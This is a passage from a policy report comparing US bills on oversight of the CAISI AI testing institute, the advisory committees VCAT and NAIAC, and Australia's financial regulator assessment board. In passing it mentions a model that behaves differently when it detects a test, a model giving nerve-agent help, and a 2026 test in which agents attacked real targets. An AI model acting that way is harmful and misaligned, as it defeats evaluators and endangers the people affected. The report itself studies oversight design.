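Two earlier bills treat CAISI more as a research and standards body. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April, authorises $10 million for fiscal 2027 and has a six-year sunset clause. The Speaker sent it to seven committees, which can slow a bill down. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in February. Its section on CAISI sets no budget or end date. Cantwell said it would bring government and private experts together to write voluntary standards,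 and Young wanted AI to reflect American values, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but did not become law.

The sixth proposal, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST. Its duties would differ from those of a review board, despite its name.

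### Who would judge CAISI's effectiveness

The table shows how each text answers three questions about oversight.

| Proposal | Who assesses the institute's work | Who controls or protects its findings | Who sees the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The commerce secretary, in an annual report | CAISI's director, subject to NIST's internal review and company consent | Two congressional committees |
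| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI's own director, in an annual report | CAISI's director, subject to company consent | Two congressional committees |
| American Leadership in AI Act | NIST's director, with a consortium that looks for gaps | NIST's director, under scientific integrity rules | Two committees get the director's report; CAISI gets the consortium's advice |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Nobody has a specific duty to; NIST's director reports on a consortium's contributions | Companies decide which of their material is confidential | Two committees see the report on contributions |
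| FRONTIER Act | Nobody reviews CAISI; the Government Accountability Office reviews private auditors | The bill protects audit reports, not CAISI's findings | Two committees see the report on auditors |
| Warner's bill | Nobody; the Risk Board reassesses its own methods | No protection for CAISI's findings | No assessment to see |

Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would report each year within 90 days of the president's budget. The report would cover CAISI's budget, its consultations with other agencies, gaps in its staffing, foreign competition, and new capabilities that might affect security. It would also describe "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for evaluating CAISI's activities.

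That last item comes closest to an effectiveness review, but it requires the secretary only to describe how CAISI's performance would be measured, not to report the results. If the metric were the share of major American models CAISI tested before release, the secretary would not have to say what that share was. The secretary also appoints CAISI's director and sets its priorities, so a bad result would partly reflect on the person writing the report.

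The Great American AI Act draft would require a similar report from CAISI's director. Congress would hear from the person who knows the tests, and a director who was short of staff could say so in a legally required document. But directors have an interest in describing their own work favourably, and they would be writing under a secretary who could replace them. Federal agencies also normally clear reports to Congress with the White House budget office, and the draft does not exempt this report.

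The American Leadership in AI Act would have the director of NIST, who may also serve as head of CAISI, write the report. The report would only have to summarize the budget and describe goals and metrics. The bill's consortium is more promising. Its members would come from universities, federal laboratories, industry and civil society, and one of its goals would be to identify gaps in CAISI's activities and recommend how to fill them. For example, a university researcher on the consortium could point out that CAISI had no good way to test a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

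The consortium would have no right to inspect CAISI's files, and CAISI would have no duty to respond to its recommendations. The consortium would both support CAISI's work and look for faults in it, and developers could be members. The bill requires one report to Congress about the consortium, within two years, but that report summarises what members contributed and might leave out an embarrassing gap. The Senate bill's consortium would only support CAISI's work, with an annual report on its contributions.

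None of these bills requires anyone to publish the reports. The reports go to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairs can release them, question witnesses about them, or ignore them.

CAISI is already subject to some outside scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can evaluate its work on its own initiative or at a committee's request. The Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate it, and some advisory committees cover parts of its field. None of the six proposals would require these bodies to review CAISI's tests regularly.

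The sunset clauses would at least make Congress reconsider CAISI. But H.R. 9363 would let CAISI's legal basis expire without requiring an evaluation first, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate its AI Office by a set date. Members deciding on renewal would depend largely on five years of reports from commerce secretaries. The draft's three-year limit would leave even less time. CAISI would have to hire staff, write rules for auditors and license them before anyone could judge whether the system worked, and by then Congress would already be debating renewal. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could also lobby Congress to let the clause take effect, which would be easier than getting a permanent law repealed.

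H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the secretary to study moving CAISI out of NIST and what extra powers and money it needs. Congress would receive the results within 30 days. Because the study would be about CAISI's place in the department, the secretary could complete it without examining any test records.

### Protection from superiors

None of the four bills that would establish CAISI in law gives its head a fixed term or removal protection, and a 2026 Supreme Court ruling has limited Congress's power to give agency officials such protections. H.R. 9363 requires the secretary to choose a director with suitable experience, but it would not have prevented the White House from having Burns removed after four days. It also has no provisions on the department's website, so the department could still have taken down the page on testing agreements.

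The bill would make more difference to the June decision on publication. Under it, the director "may" publish any evaluation the director considers appropriate. A director with that legal discretion would have better grounds for resisting an order to stop publishing, because the decision would belong to the director and not to the secretary. But "may" also allows a director to publish nothing, and a secretary who wanted nothing published could appoint a director willing to comply.

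Publications would also have to go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director considered that practicable and appropriate. Reviewers could catch a badly designed test before it embarrassed the institute or misled officials. But they would review only the documents submitted to them, so the process could not reveal that CAISI had shelved others.

The American Leadership in AI Act has the best protection for staff. CAISI would have to follow federal scientific integrity policies, and NIST's director would have to provide a confidential and anonymous way to report violations. Employees, consortium members, affiliated researchers and members of the public could use it. A tester could, for example, report a superior who rewrote a finding to suit a company. The bill does not designate an investigator outside NIST, which would be a problem if the complaint concerned NIST's director.

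The draft also has a whistleblower provision, which would stop AI companies from retaliating against their workers and contractors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The provision was not written to protect a government scientist whose department had suppressed a test.

### Company consent and what a reviewer could publish

H.R. 9363 and the draft have nearly the same confidentiality rule. Information that a company gives CAISI is exempt from freedom of information requests, CAISI may not make it public without the company's consent, and no government may use it to regulate the company's related activity. Without the rule, developers who share models voluntarily might stop, because the models' weaknesses could appear in a public report or a regulator's file.

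H.R. 9363 does not specify whether CAISI's own measurements count as information that a company "shared with or provided to" the director. Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives useful help with a nerve agent. The director may publish evaluations, but the company could argue that publishing this one requires its consent because it relies on the model, settings and safeguards the company supplied. A cautious government lawyer would probably advise asking the company first.

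Companies would then have some choice over which results the public saw, and they would probably agree more readily to publish good ones. The published results could also focus disproportionately on foreign models, because CAISI needs no confidential help from a developer to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025, it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. A reader of CAISI's public work might conclude that Chinese models had most of the faults, when American companies had kept theirs private.

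A review board could check for this only if it could see the unpublished evaluations. H.R. 9363 restricts publishing company information and using it to regulate. The bill does not expressly forbid CAISI from showing that information to another part of the government, so a board with a right of access might be able to read it in confidence. The board could then report, for example, that CAISI had allowed too few attempts in a series of biology tests, but it might need the company's permission to name the model or describe the failure.

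The Senate bill would be harder for a reviewer to work with. Only CAISI and the company that supplied confidential material could see it, and the company decides what is confidential. Read literally, that shuts out a review board, and it might give CAISI grounds to refuse GAO too. The bill allows NIST's director to release combined information with identifying details removed, but there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess whose model had failed.

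### Who would pay

CAISI currently depends on annual appropriations, apart from a $10 million government technology loan that CAISI is spending over two years, according to Transformer. The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to the private auditors it licensed. The fees could not exceed the cost of CAISI's work under the relevant sections. They would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend from it without a further vote in Congress.

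With fee funding, a secretary or committee that disliked CAISI's findings could not defund it simply by cutting its appropriation. Companies could not withhold the fees as punishment either, because payment would be compulsory once CAISI had set the fees by rule.

The companies would still have some influence. CAISI would have to propose its fees publicly and consider comments, so the developers it tests could argue over its budget and might challenge the fee rule in court. CAISI would also lose income if it withdrew an auditor's licence for poor work, and it might lose fees from several auditors if it found that a common method was useless. The cap on fees reduces the temptation to license leniently, since CAISI could not make a profit from doing so, but it would still need money to pay its staff.

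A reviewer would need to look for that kind of leniency, so it could not easily rely on the same income. The bill lets the fees recover only CAISI's own costs, so a board would need separate money from Congress or an amendment. If Congress funded the board from the same account, the board would also depend on the developers and have a stake in how much CAISI collected. Fee income also weakens the existing check of annual appropriations, because a body that needs less money from appropriators has less to explain to them each year.

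### The FRONTIER Act's reviewer for private auditors

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license auditors. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, with no Senate vote and no fixed term. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives CAISI no role. If this bill and H.R. 9363 both passed, the Commerce Department would have a testing institute and a separate AI security office, and a reviewer of one would often need records from the other.

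In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, calls it targeted and says researchers and civil society advocates helped improve it. Policy Gradients, a think tank newsletter, also favors the bill and explains that it matches the depth of auditing to a developer's size. Large developers would need an outside audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. Only the very largest would need a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough.

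*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is more sceptical. It predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", with fewer resources for the under secretary than CAISI would have had under the earlier draft. The bill's text partly supports that worry, because it lets the under secretary charge large developers for the cost of a public register but not for the rest of the office's work.

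The bill requires private auditors to show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They can lose their licences if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. They have a right to see unredacted records and interview staff, and must state in their reports any important limit on their access.

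A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its auditor how it was responding to the recommendations. The auditor would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate, and the under secretary would receive a full report within 30 days of the original assessment. The developer would also have to publish a version of the assessment and give reasons for anything it removed. These provisions include nearly everything a statutory review board would need, including a duty to respond by set deadlines, but Congress would be applying them to companies, not to a government institute.

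The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would have to report every year to two congressional committees on how many licensed auditors there were, whether they could meet demand, and what kept new ones out of the market. It would also evaluate the auditors' independence from the AI industry and recommend changes to protect it. Because GAO answers to Congress, neither the commerce secretary nor the developers could edit the report.

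A few more lines of text could extend the same kind of mandate to CAISI. As written, the mandate does not even require GAO to evaluate the office that licenses the auditors, though GAO would struggle to explain why auditors had become too close to developers without examining who had approved them. The under secretary's annual report, due from January 2028, would contain anonymous, combined information about safety incidents at companies, but would not have to assess how well the office had handled them.

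The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. If the secretary had published relevant testing methods, the decision would need a technical assessment that used them, so the department would have a small reason not to publish any. Developers could challenge a suspension at a hearing and in court.

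### Senator Warner's AI Risk Board

Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set up the AI Risk Board. The board would develop a process for deciding which capabilities make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It would also write best practices, such as standard formats for the documents that describe models and advice on how much developers should spend on safety research. The board would have to reassess its methods and advice periodically, but it would not have to review CAISI or any other government tester.

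Adding that duty later would be awkward because, if CAISI used the board's methods and missed a danger, the board would have to decide whether CAISI had applied them badly or the methods were wrong. The board's membership would make that judgement harder. The heads of NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other departments or agencies would each choose at least one member, so NIST's director would help choose the people judging NIST's own institute. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some who work with AI developers.

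The conflict-of-interest rules are reasonable but limited. Members would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties and recuse themselves from decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. But a general definition of a dangerous model affects every developer at once, so a company's expert might seldom have to recuse themselves.

The board would have some independence from the secretary. Members would elect their own chair and vote to fill vacant seats, so a secretary could not empty the board by declining to appoint anyone. Members would serve for up to three years and could serve a second term. The secretary would still decide whether each new member could see classified information, and anyone denied access would lose their seat. The secretary could use this power to protect secrets or to remove a critic, and the bill provides no appeal.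 The secretary could also close meetings to the public to protect secret or commercially sensitive information.

Warner's bill has stricter rules on access to models than the others. A developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a powerful model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. Developers that didn't comply could face penalties of at least $100,000 a day. The most important pre-deployment evaluations might then take place at an intelligence agency, where a reviewer would need high-level clearances and could publish much less. A law that covered only CAISI would not apply to those evaluations.

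### Prospects

Congress made little progress in the autumn, even as concern grew. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate leaders were discussing a different plan, in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules. Auditors with that power would have far more influence than CAISI has today, but the reported talks included no mention of overseeing them.

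In October Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with two Democratic colleagues, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. That month Cantwell published a framework under which NIST would set safety standards and government and independent experts would test models. She is the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that would receive the reports on CAISI. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

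## The statutory advisory committees that already cover the American institute

None of the pending bills would give CAISI an independent reviewer, but two existing laws provide for committees of outsiders whose duties arguably include reviewing it. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) must review NIST as a whole. It still meets, and CAISI officials brief it, but its advice on AI has been too general to show whether the institute does its job well. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advises the president on AI policy. It helped shape the institute at the start, but by February 2026 it had held no public meeting under the second Trump administration.

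### What the law asks of the Visiting Committee

*Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code requires NIST's director to appoint at least nine members to VCAT, a majority of them from American industry and none of them federal employees. Members serve three-year terms, and anyone who completes two full terms in a row must wait a year before returning. Under the law, the director should consider candidates recommended by the National Academies, professional societies, and business and labor associations, but doesn't have to accept them.

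VCAT must review NIST's general policy, organization, budget and programs, and make recommendations. This includes CAISI, which is part of NIST. The committee must work within national policies set by the president and Congress, so it could not tell CAISI to stop concentrating on national security. But it could say that CAISI's tests were a poor way to protect national security, which is the kind of judgement an effectiveness review would make.

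Each year the committee reports to the commerce secretary, who passes the report to Congress. The report is due within 30 days of the president's budget request and must identify NIST research that could help American companies compete in the long term. The committee can also send reports on specific policy matters to the secretary and Congress whenever it sees fit. This power is valuable because members who thought a secretary was burying CAISI's findings could write to Congress directly.

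The section does not give the committee a right to see documents or interview staff, require NIST to answer its recommendations, or protect its members from removal.

Until 1988, the law came closer to creating a reviewer. It required a visiting committee to inspect the agency at least once a year and report to the secretary on the efficiency of its scientific work and the condition of its equipment. Congress then replaced that duty with the present one and described the committee as NIST's "private sector policy advisor". In 2007, Congress cut the minimum number of meetings from four a year to two. Members could still examine scientific work closely, but the law no longer requires it.

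### What the committee has said about AI

VCAT's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024) record that Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, announced the institute's leadership to the committee. Four months later the institute's first head, Elizabeth Kelly, described plans to test models and tell developers, before release, where they might need better safeguards. Members then discussed topics including the misuse of models, sharing information with allies and the institute's plans for the next twelve months, according to VCAT's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024).

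At the same meeting, a budget official explained that NIST had taken $10 million from its basic research funding to launch the institute, in a year when that account had already shrunk by $33 million. VCAT has to consider NIST as a whole, and funding AI testing may leave less money for atomic clocks or calibration. A board that reviewed only the institute would not have to weigh its needs against NIST's other work, though it might also be too quick to recommend a bigger budget.

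In October 2024 Locascio gave the committee an overview of NIST's AI work. VCAT's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) record a discussion of the institute's evaluations with leading developers and how to keep NIST from becoming a regulator. Members also talked about explaining why complex models produce false output and treating AI practice as a discipline. Several of these points became recommendations the following spring.

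VCAT's *2024 Annual Report*, published in April 2025, praised the institute for the "rapid progress made in the last year". It mentioned the agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a consortium with more than 280 members, and the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. All of this was progress in setting up the institute. The report did not discuss whether the tests measured the right dangers or led any developer to repair a safeguard.

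None of the report's 19 recommendations names the institute. Five concern AI, and NIST's chief of staff answered them two months later. The table summarises the answers, which Boehm (2025) gave on NIST's behalf in *NIST's Response to VCAT 2024 Annual Report Recommendations*.

| What the committee recommended | What NIST answered |
|---|---|
| Explain in AI guidelines how the technology works and why it produces false output | This was probably beyond NIST's mission |
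| Balance science against outside requests, so that AI work does not fragment | All of NIST's AI work already served a common goal |
| Develop a strategy for responsible AI practices inside NIST | NIST publishes voluntary guidelines and helps other agencies use them |
| Put resources into measuring how much energy AI uses | NIST planned to release a report later in 2025 |
| Give staff more chances to learn about AI | NIST held events and was trying out a language model on its own computers |

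The third answer mostly failed to address the committee's question about NIST's own practices and instead described what NIST does for others. But the recommendation was so vague that almost any activity could count as a response. NIST's refusal of the first recommendation was more useful, because the committee at least learned what NIST considered outside its job. The year before, *NIST Response to VCAT 2023 Annual Report Recommendations* (Locascio, 2024) mentioned the institute only as an example of work that combined AI with biotechnology and cybersecurity.

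The committee can be much more specific. After a death in one of NIST's laboratories, it spent several meetings on workplace safety and recommended numerical targets. NIST set targets, including one for every employee to complete safety training, and built a dashboard to track them. In June 2024, the safety chief told members that inspectors had covered 3,700 of 9,339 spaces the previous year, although the rules required them to cover every space. The committee then asked for data by unit, job category and seniority.

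If the committee took a similar approach to CAISI, it might start with the share of major American models CAISI tested before release, how many attempts CAISI allowed in each test, and how often a developer changed something as a result. The committee could track those numbers from year to year, but it would need members who understood the tests and more time than it has been giving the subject.

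NIST's *February 11-12, 2026 VCAT Agenda* (2026) set aside one hour for a panel on AI. Only one of the four speakers, Austin Mayron, then CAISI's acting director, came from the institute. When the committee met on 27 March, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, and three other officials briefed it on AI across NIST. According to VCAT's *Minutes, March 27, 2026* (2026), the discussion afterwards covered coordination between laboratories, NIST's own use of AI and the future of the consortium. The meeting lasted less than six hours and also covered wildfire evacuation, a research reactor and wireless networks.

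The committee's members planned to focus their next annual report on NIST's budget and on congressional earmarks, which had reached $663 million, or 36 percent of the total. This focus makes sense for a committee responsible for all of NIST, whose internal research funding was shrinking, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know about CAISI.

The next meeting was scheduled for 16 and 17 June. CAISI had lost its new director that spring, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing assessments. The agenda, NIST's *June 16* (2026), had sessions on manufacturing, cybersecurity, robotics, quantum science, biotechnology and standards, but none on AI or CAISI. Members could have raised the subject during the general updates or in private, but a body whose main job was to protect the institute would probably have put CAISI on the agenda.

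### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created NAIAC through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The commerce secretary appoints its members, who advise the president on how AI affects subjects such as competition, the economy, law and international relations. The committee was busy at first. It held 26 public sessions and produced 18 recommendation papers between May 2022 and June 2024, according to slides from NIST (2024).

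One of those papers, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute*, appeared in December 2023, a month after the Biden administration announced the institute. In it, the committee connected the institute to its earlier proposals, including an observatory to measure AI progress around the world. The committee also wanted a suitable place for countries to reach agreement on AI issues, and noted that Britain was putting an initial £100 million into its own institute.

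This advice covered what to build and how seriously to fund it. NAIAC could have checked a year or two later what had become of its suggestions, but it would then have been judging a plan it had helped write. In January 2025 it drafted a report for the incoming administration that proposed solutions to ten AI policy issues (NAIAC, 2025). When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June and gave it a new emphasis, NAIAC, which Congress had created to advise on AI, held no public meeting to discuss the change.

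The committee held no public meetings, even though the 2020 law remained in force throughout. VCAT is somewhat better protected against being left idle, because its law requires at least two meetings a year and a third of its members can demand a meeting in writing.

### Balance, open meetings and the federal officer

Both committees come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs most groups of outsiders that advise the federal government. Congress passed it to let the public know who was advising officials and to stop private interests from advising them in secret.

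The act requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents and the work it has to do, but it does not set quotas. VCAT can therefore have an industry majority, as its own law requires, and still count as balanced, because its work is to give NIST advice from the private sector. The same majority would be harder to defend on a board that reviewed tests of companies' products, because companies that build AI models have an obvious interest in how the government tests them. Vinton Cerf, then a Google executive, attended the October 2024 discussion of the institute as a member, and Joseph Broz of IBM attended as a candidate and later joined. Neither man did anything improper, and the two newest members in March 2026 came from universities.

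Ethics rules deal with part of this problem. Each year a Commerce Department lawyer briefs members on conflicts of interest and financial disclosure. Members may not represent a company to NIST or the department to influence government action. The committee's quorum is a majority of the members who have no conflict in the matter, so it can still act when several must recuse themselves. These rules would cover an executive who lobbied for an employer's model, but they would do less about a general preference for lenient testing, which someone from industry might sincerely hold.

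Meetings must normally be open to the public, with advance notice and a chance to speak or send comments. For the June 2026 meeting, the notice in the Federal Register (2026) offered about half an hour for public comments, at three to five minutes a speaker. NIST closed the first two hours, when members were to discuss its organization, budgets and priorities with senior officials. A Commerce Department official approved the closure, reasoning that early disclosure could seriously frustrate the agency's plans. Closing the session is a reasonable way to get frank talk about a budget, but members could hear about a cut to CAISI and object to it without the public knowing.

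The law also allows a committee to close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, so the committee could still review tests on unreleased models, discussing the details in private and publishing its general conclusions. Members would need security clearances for some of the material, and NIST would have to be willing to show it to them.

The act also requires a designated federal officer for each committee. The officer must approve every meeting in advance and attend it, and can adjourn it when that is in the public interest. For a committee like VCAT, the officer also approves the agenda. VCAT's officer, Stephanie Shaw, works in NIST's program coordination office and counts the ballots when members elect their chair. Someone has to publish the notices and make sure the committee follows the law, but the role also gives an employee of the agency under review a legal say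 over when its reviewers meet and what they discuss. There is no sign that Shaw has blocked a meeting or a topic. It is unclear whether the officer could refuse a meeting that a third of VCAT's members had demanded.

### Can an agency's head appoint an independent reviewer?

Suppose a member of VCAT suspects that CAISI shelved a biology test because the results embarrassed a favored company. The member cannot demand the test records, so they may be unable to pursue the suspicion unless someone at NIST agrees to help. They can ask for time on the agenda, but a NIST employee must approve the agenda. The committee's law allows it up to four professional staff, who could help, but NIST's director appoints them after consulting the chair. If the committee established what happened, it could send a special report directly to Congress. The director would then decide whether to give the member another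 term. Without removal protection, the director could probably dismiss the member sooner, because the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove, and administrations have used that power to empty other federal boards.

There is still a good case for letting the director choose the members. NIST's director knows which skills the agency lacks and can persuade busy experts to serve. Officials may also speak more freely to people they trust and accept their criticism more readily. VCAT made this argument in 2001, when it reported that it spoke candidly with NIST's representatives and saw "much evidence of constructive response". This is weak evidence because the committee was describing its own relationship with the agency, but the later work on safety targets supports it. Members with established careers also have little to fear from losing a part-time seat.

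The exchange also used to be quicker. The list of VCAT's *Letter Reports* from 2003 to 2005 shows that the committee wrote to NIST's director after its quarterly meetings and usually got an answer within about a month. For example, NIST replied on 28 July 2004 to a letter dated 30 June. The committee could return to this practice without a change in the law. A new AI model may appear between two meetings, so a short letter about one bad test could be more useful than a paragraph in the next annual report.

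Friendly criticism works best when the director wants to fix the problem. The committee's most forceful warnings in its 2024 report were about decaying buildings and a shortage of money for measurement science, which the director could cite when asking Congress for funds. A finding that the director had let a company soften a test would be much less welcome, and the director would have chosen everyone who could make it.

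Pressure on CAISI can also come from above NIST. NIST's director serves under the commerce secretary, and the orders of spring 2026 came from the White House and the Commerce Department. A director who disagreed with such orders might welcome a committee that could complain to Congress when the director could not. But a director who wanted to keep the job could appoint members unlikely to complain. VCAT is therefore independent enough to give NIST honest advice about running the institute, but Congress could not rely on it to find out whether NIST or its superiors had interfered with a test.

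In 2001 VCAT compared its conclusions with in-depth studies of NIST's science by a separate Board of Assessment and found them consistent. If specialists checked CAISI's tests in a similar way, VCAT could concentrate on whether CAISI had the right priorities and enough money. The specialists would need their own right to see the records and would need to be appointed by someone other than NIST's director.

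## Australia's board for assessing its financial regulators

Unlike the American committees, Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) has a legal right to see the records of the agencies it reviews, and those agencies do not choose its members. The FRAA assesses the effectiveness and capability of two agencies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices the conduct of companies and financial firms. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the safety of banks, insurers and superannuation funds, which hold Australians' retirement savings.

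The authority reviewed each agency once in its first two years. All three members then resigned, and no review has followed.

### Why the royal commission wanted a new board

Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led a royal commission into misconduct by Australian financial firms and found that the two regulators had not dealt with it adequately. In the Financial Services Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019), he explained what each of the bodies already overseeing the regulators missed. Members of parliamentary committees had little time to prepare and often lacked the training to assess complex material. Ministers could set some priorities but could not be expected to review an agency's work comprehensively every year. The regulators assessed themselves against a government framework, but this mostly covered how they treated businesses and the public. The national auditor checked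 their accounts every year but reviewed their performance only occasionally.

Nobody was required to regularly assess how well Australia's financial regulators did their jobs. An earlier inquiry, led by the banker David Murray, had recommended a board to do this every year. ASIC's chair, James Shipton, suggested giving the task to the Council of Financial Regulators, where the heads of the agencies meet. Hayne rejected this because the council exists to coordinate its members, and he thought asking it to judge them would change it radically.

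Hayne also warned against relying on numbers. Counting the court cases ASIC had brought would reveal little about its approach to enforcement unless somebody evaluated the decisions behind them.

### What the 2021 act provides

Parliament created the authority with the *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). The act gave the authority less freedom than Hayne had wanted.

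| Subject | Hayne's recommendation | The act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews | A report on each agency at least every two years, and a capability review at least every four | One combined review of each agency every two years, which Parliament changed to five in 2025 |
| Extra reports | Whenever the authority thinks them necessary | Only when the minister asks |
| Choice of subjects | The authority is independent of government | The minister can add subjects or rule them out |
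| Access | Inspect either agency at will and demand documents | Demand documents, information and answers, with reasonable notice |
| Orders | Direct the agencies on rules that hold senior managers accountable | None |

The most serious weakness is the minister's power over which subjects the authority assesses. Nobody may direct the authority on how it conducts an assessment or what it writes. But a minister who feared criticism of ASIC's enforcement could tell the authority to leave enforcement out, and it would have to comply. The act does not require the minister to put that instruction in writing or make it public.

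The authority has a chair and two other members, all part-time. The minister appoints them for up to five years at a time and ten in total. The minister can dismiss them only for causes such as misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy, missing three meetings in a row, or doing paid work that, in the minister's opinion, conflicts with the role.

The authority has no employees. The Treasury, which is responsible for both agencies, lends it staff, who take directions from the authority while they work for it. Hayne had accepted such an arrangement. But these officials will probably return to ordinary Treasury jobs, which might make them reluctant to blame the Treasury for an agency's problems. The original bill gave the head of the Treasury a seat on the authority, according to REB (2021), but the act does not.

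Both agencies and their staff must cooperate, and they cannot withhold a document on the grounds that it contains confidential legal advice. The act sets no penalty for refusing. The duty does not cover ministers, the Treasury or financial firms. If a minister pressed ASIC to drop an investigation, the authority could learn of it only from ASIC's files and staff.

The authority is not allowed to assess or report on "only a single case". Banking Day's *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed* explains that this limit is meant to protect the regulators' independence. Without it, a bank that lost a dispute with ASIC might try to appeal to the authority. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from using a review board to contest one bad test result. But it might also keep the board from reporting on a single serious failure, such as the 2026 test in which agents attacked real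 targets from AISI's systems, unless the board also examined other tests.

Before the authority reports, it must show the agency a draft and consider any written comments. It must also consult the agency to make sure the report contains no protected information, such as material that could harm national security or an investigation. Anyone who discloses such information without permission faces up to two years in prison.

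The report then goes to the minister. If it is a regular review, the minister must table it in both houses within 20 sitting days, which can take months because Parliament does not sit for much of the year. The authority cannot publish the review before it is tabled. The act does not require the minister to table the extra reports that ministers request, and it does not require the agencies or the government to respond.

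### The 2022 review of ASIC

The treasurer, Josh Frydenberg (2021), appointed Nicholas Moore as chair and Gina Cass-Gottlieb and Craig Drummond as members, each for five years, in *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (Members and Chair) Appointment (No. 1) 2021*. Moore was a former chief executive of Macquarie Group, according to the Australian Treasury's *Inaugural Financial Regulator Assessment Authority members appointed* (2021). Macquarie owns a bank that both agencies regulate. Moore therefore had experience of being regulated, but he came from the industry whose misconduct had led to the authority's creation.

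The FRAA's *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022) covered how ASIC set priorities, watched firms for misconduct and granted licences. The FRAA planned to cover ASIC's activities over several reviews, so that it could examine each one properly and give ASIC time to act. It left enforcement for later, although Hayne had singled that out as an important test of both agencies.

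ASIC assessed itself and supplied data. The authority surveyed its staff, interviewed its commissioners and executives, and held focus groups with senior employees. It also surveyed regulated firms and consumer groups, invited public submissions, consulted regulators in Australia and abroad, and met a group of academics. Boston Consulting Group helped find and organise the evidence.

These methods are good for finding out where staff and outsiders think an agency is weak, but less good for finding out whether its decisions were right. The review of surveillance did not look at individual cases, so readers could learn how ASIC chose which firms to watch but not whether it had missed obvious warning signs at a particular firm.

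The authority found ASIC "generally effective and capable" in the areas it reviewed. Licensing decisions were thorough, but staff shortages and poor technology slowed them. The authority's four recommendations were to substantially improve data and technology, engage better with firms and consumers, measure results better, and broaden the mix of skills among staff.

The authority recognised that closer engagement could lead to capture, and wrote that ASIC had to resist it while becoming more open.

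The authority struggled to measure how effective the regulators were. ASIC published figures such as the number of licences it granted, how long that took and the penalties it won, but none of these showed whether licensing kept dishonest people out of finance or whether penalties deterred anyone. The health of the financial system was also an unreliable measure, because it depends partly on tax policy, world markets and the work of past regulators. The authority found no settled measures anywhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was developing about 90 of its own in a three-year project. The Australian authority planned to spend the next year working out measures with ASIC and APRA.

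The government tabled the review on 25 August 2022. In its statement (Australian Treasury, *Effectiveness and capability review of ASIC*, 2022), it welcomed a finding that ASIC was "effective and capable", but left out the review's qualifier "generally". Martin, in *ASIC welcomes FRAA recommendations*, reports that ASIC welcomed the recommendations and said it would continue to implement them.

ASIC had started several projects in the relevant areas during the review, and a new digital strategy was due that August. It is hard to tell how much of this the authority caused, because agencies often fix problems when they know an examiner is coming, but ASIC might have wanted better technology anyway. The authority planned to check ASIC's progress in a second review in 2023–24.

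### The 2023 review of APRA

For its review of APRA, the authority chose a narrower subject, the superannuation industry. It examined supervision, which is meant to keep funds sound, and resolution, which means dealing with a fund that fails. Part of the evidence came from questions the authority added to APRA's own survey of the firms it regulates. The survey had a sample of 282 and a response rate of 67 percent, ranging from 44 to 85 percent across groups (APRA, 2023). Sharing a survey saves money and spares firms a second questionnaire, but firms may be less frank when the survey comes from their own supervisor.

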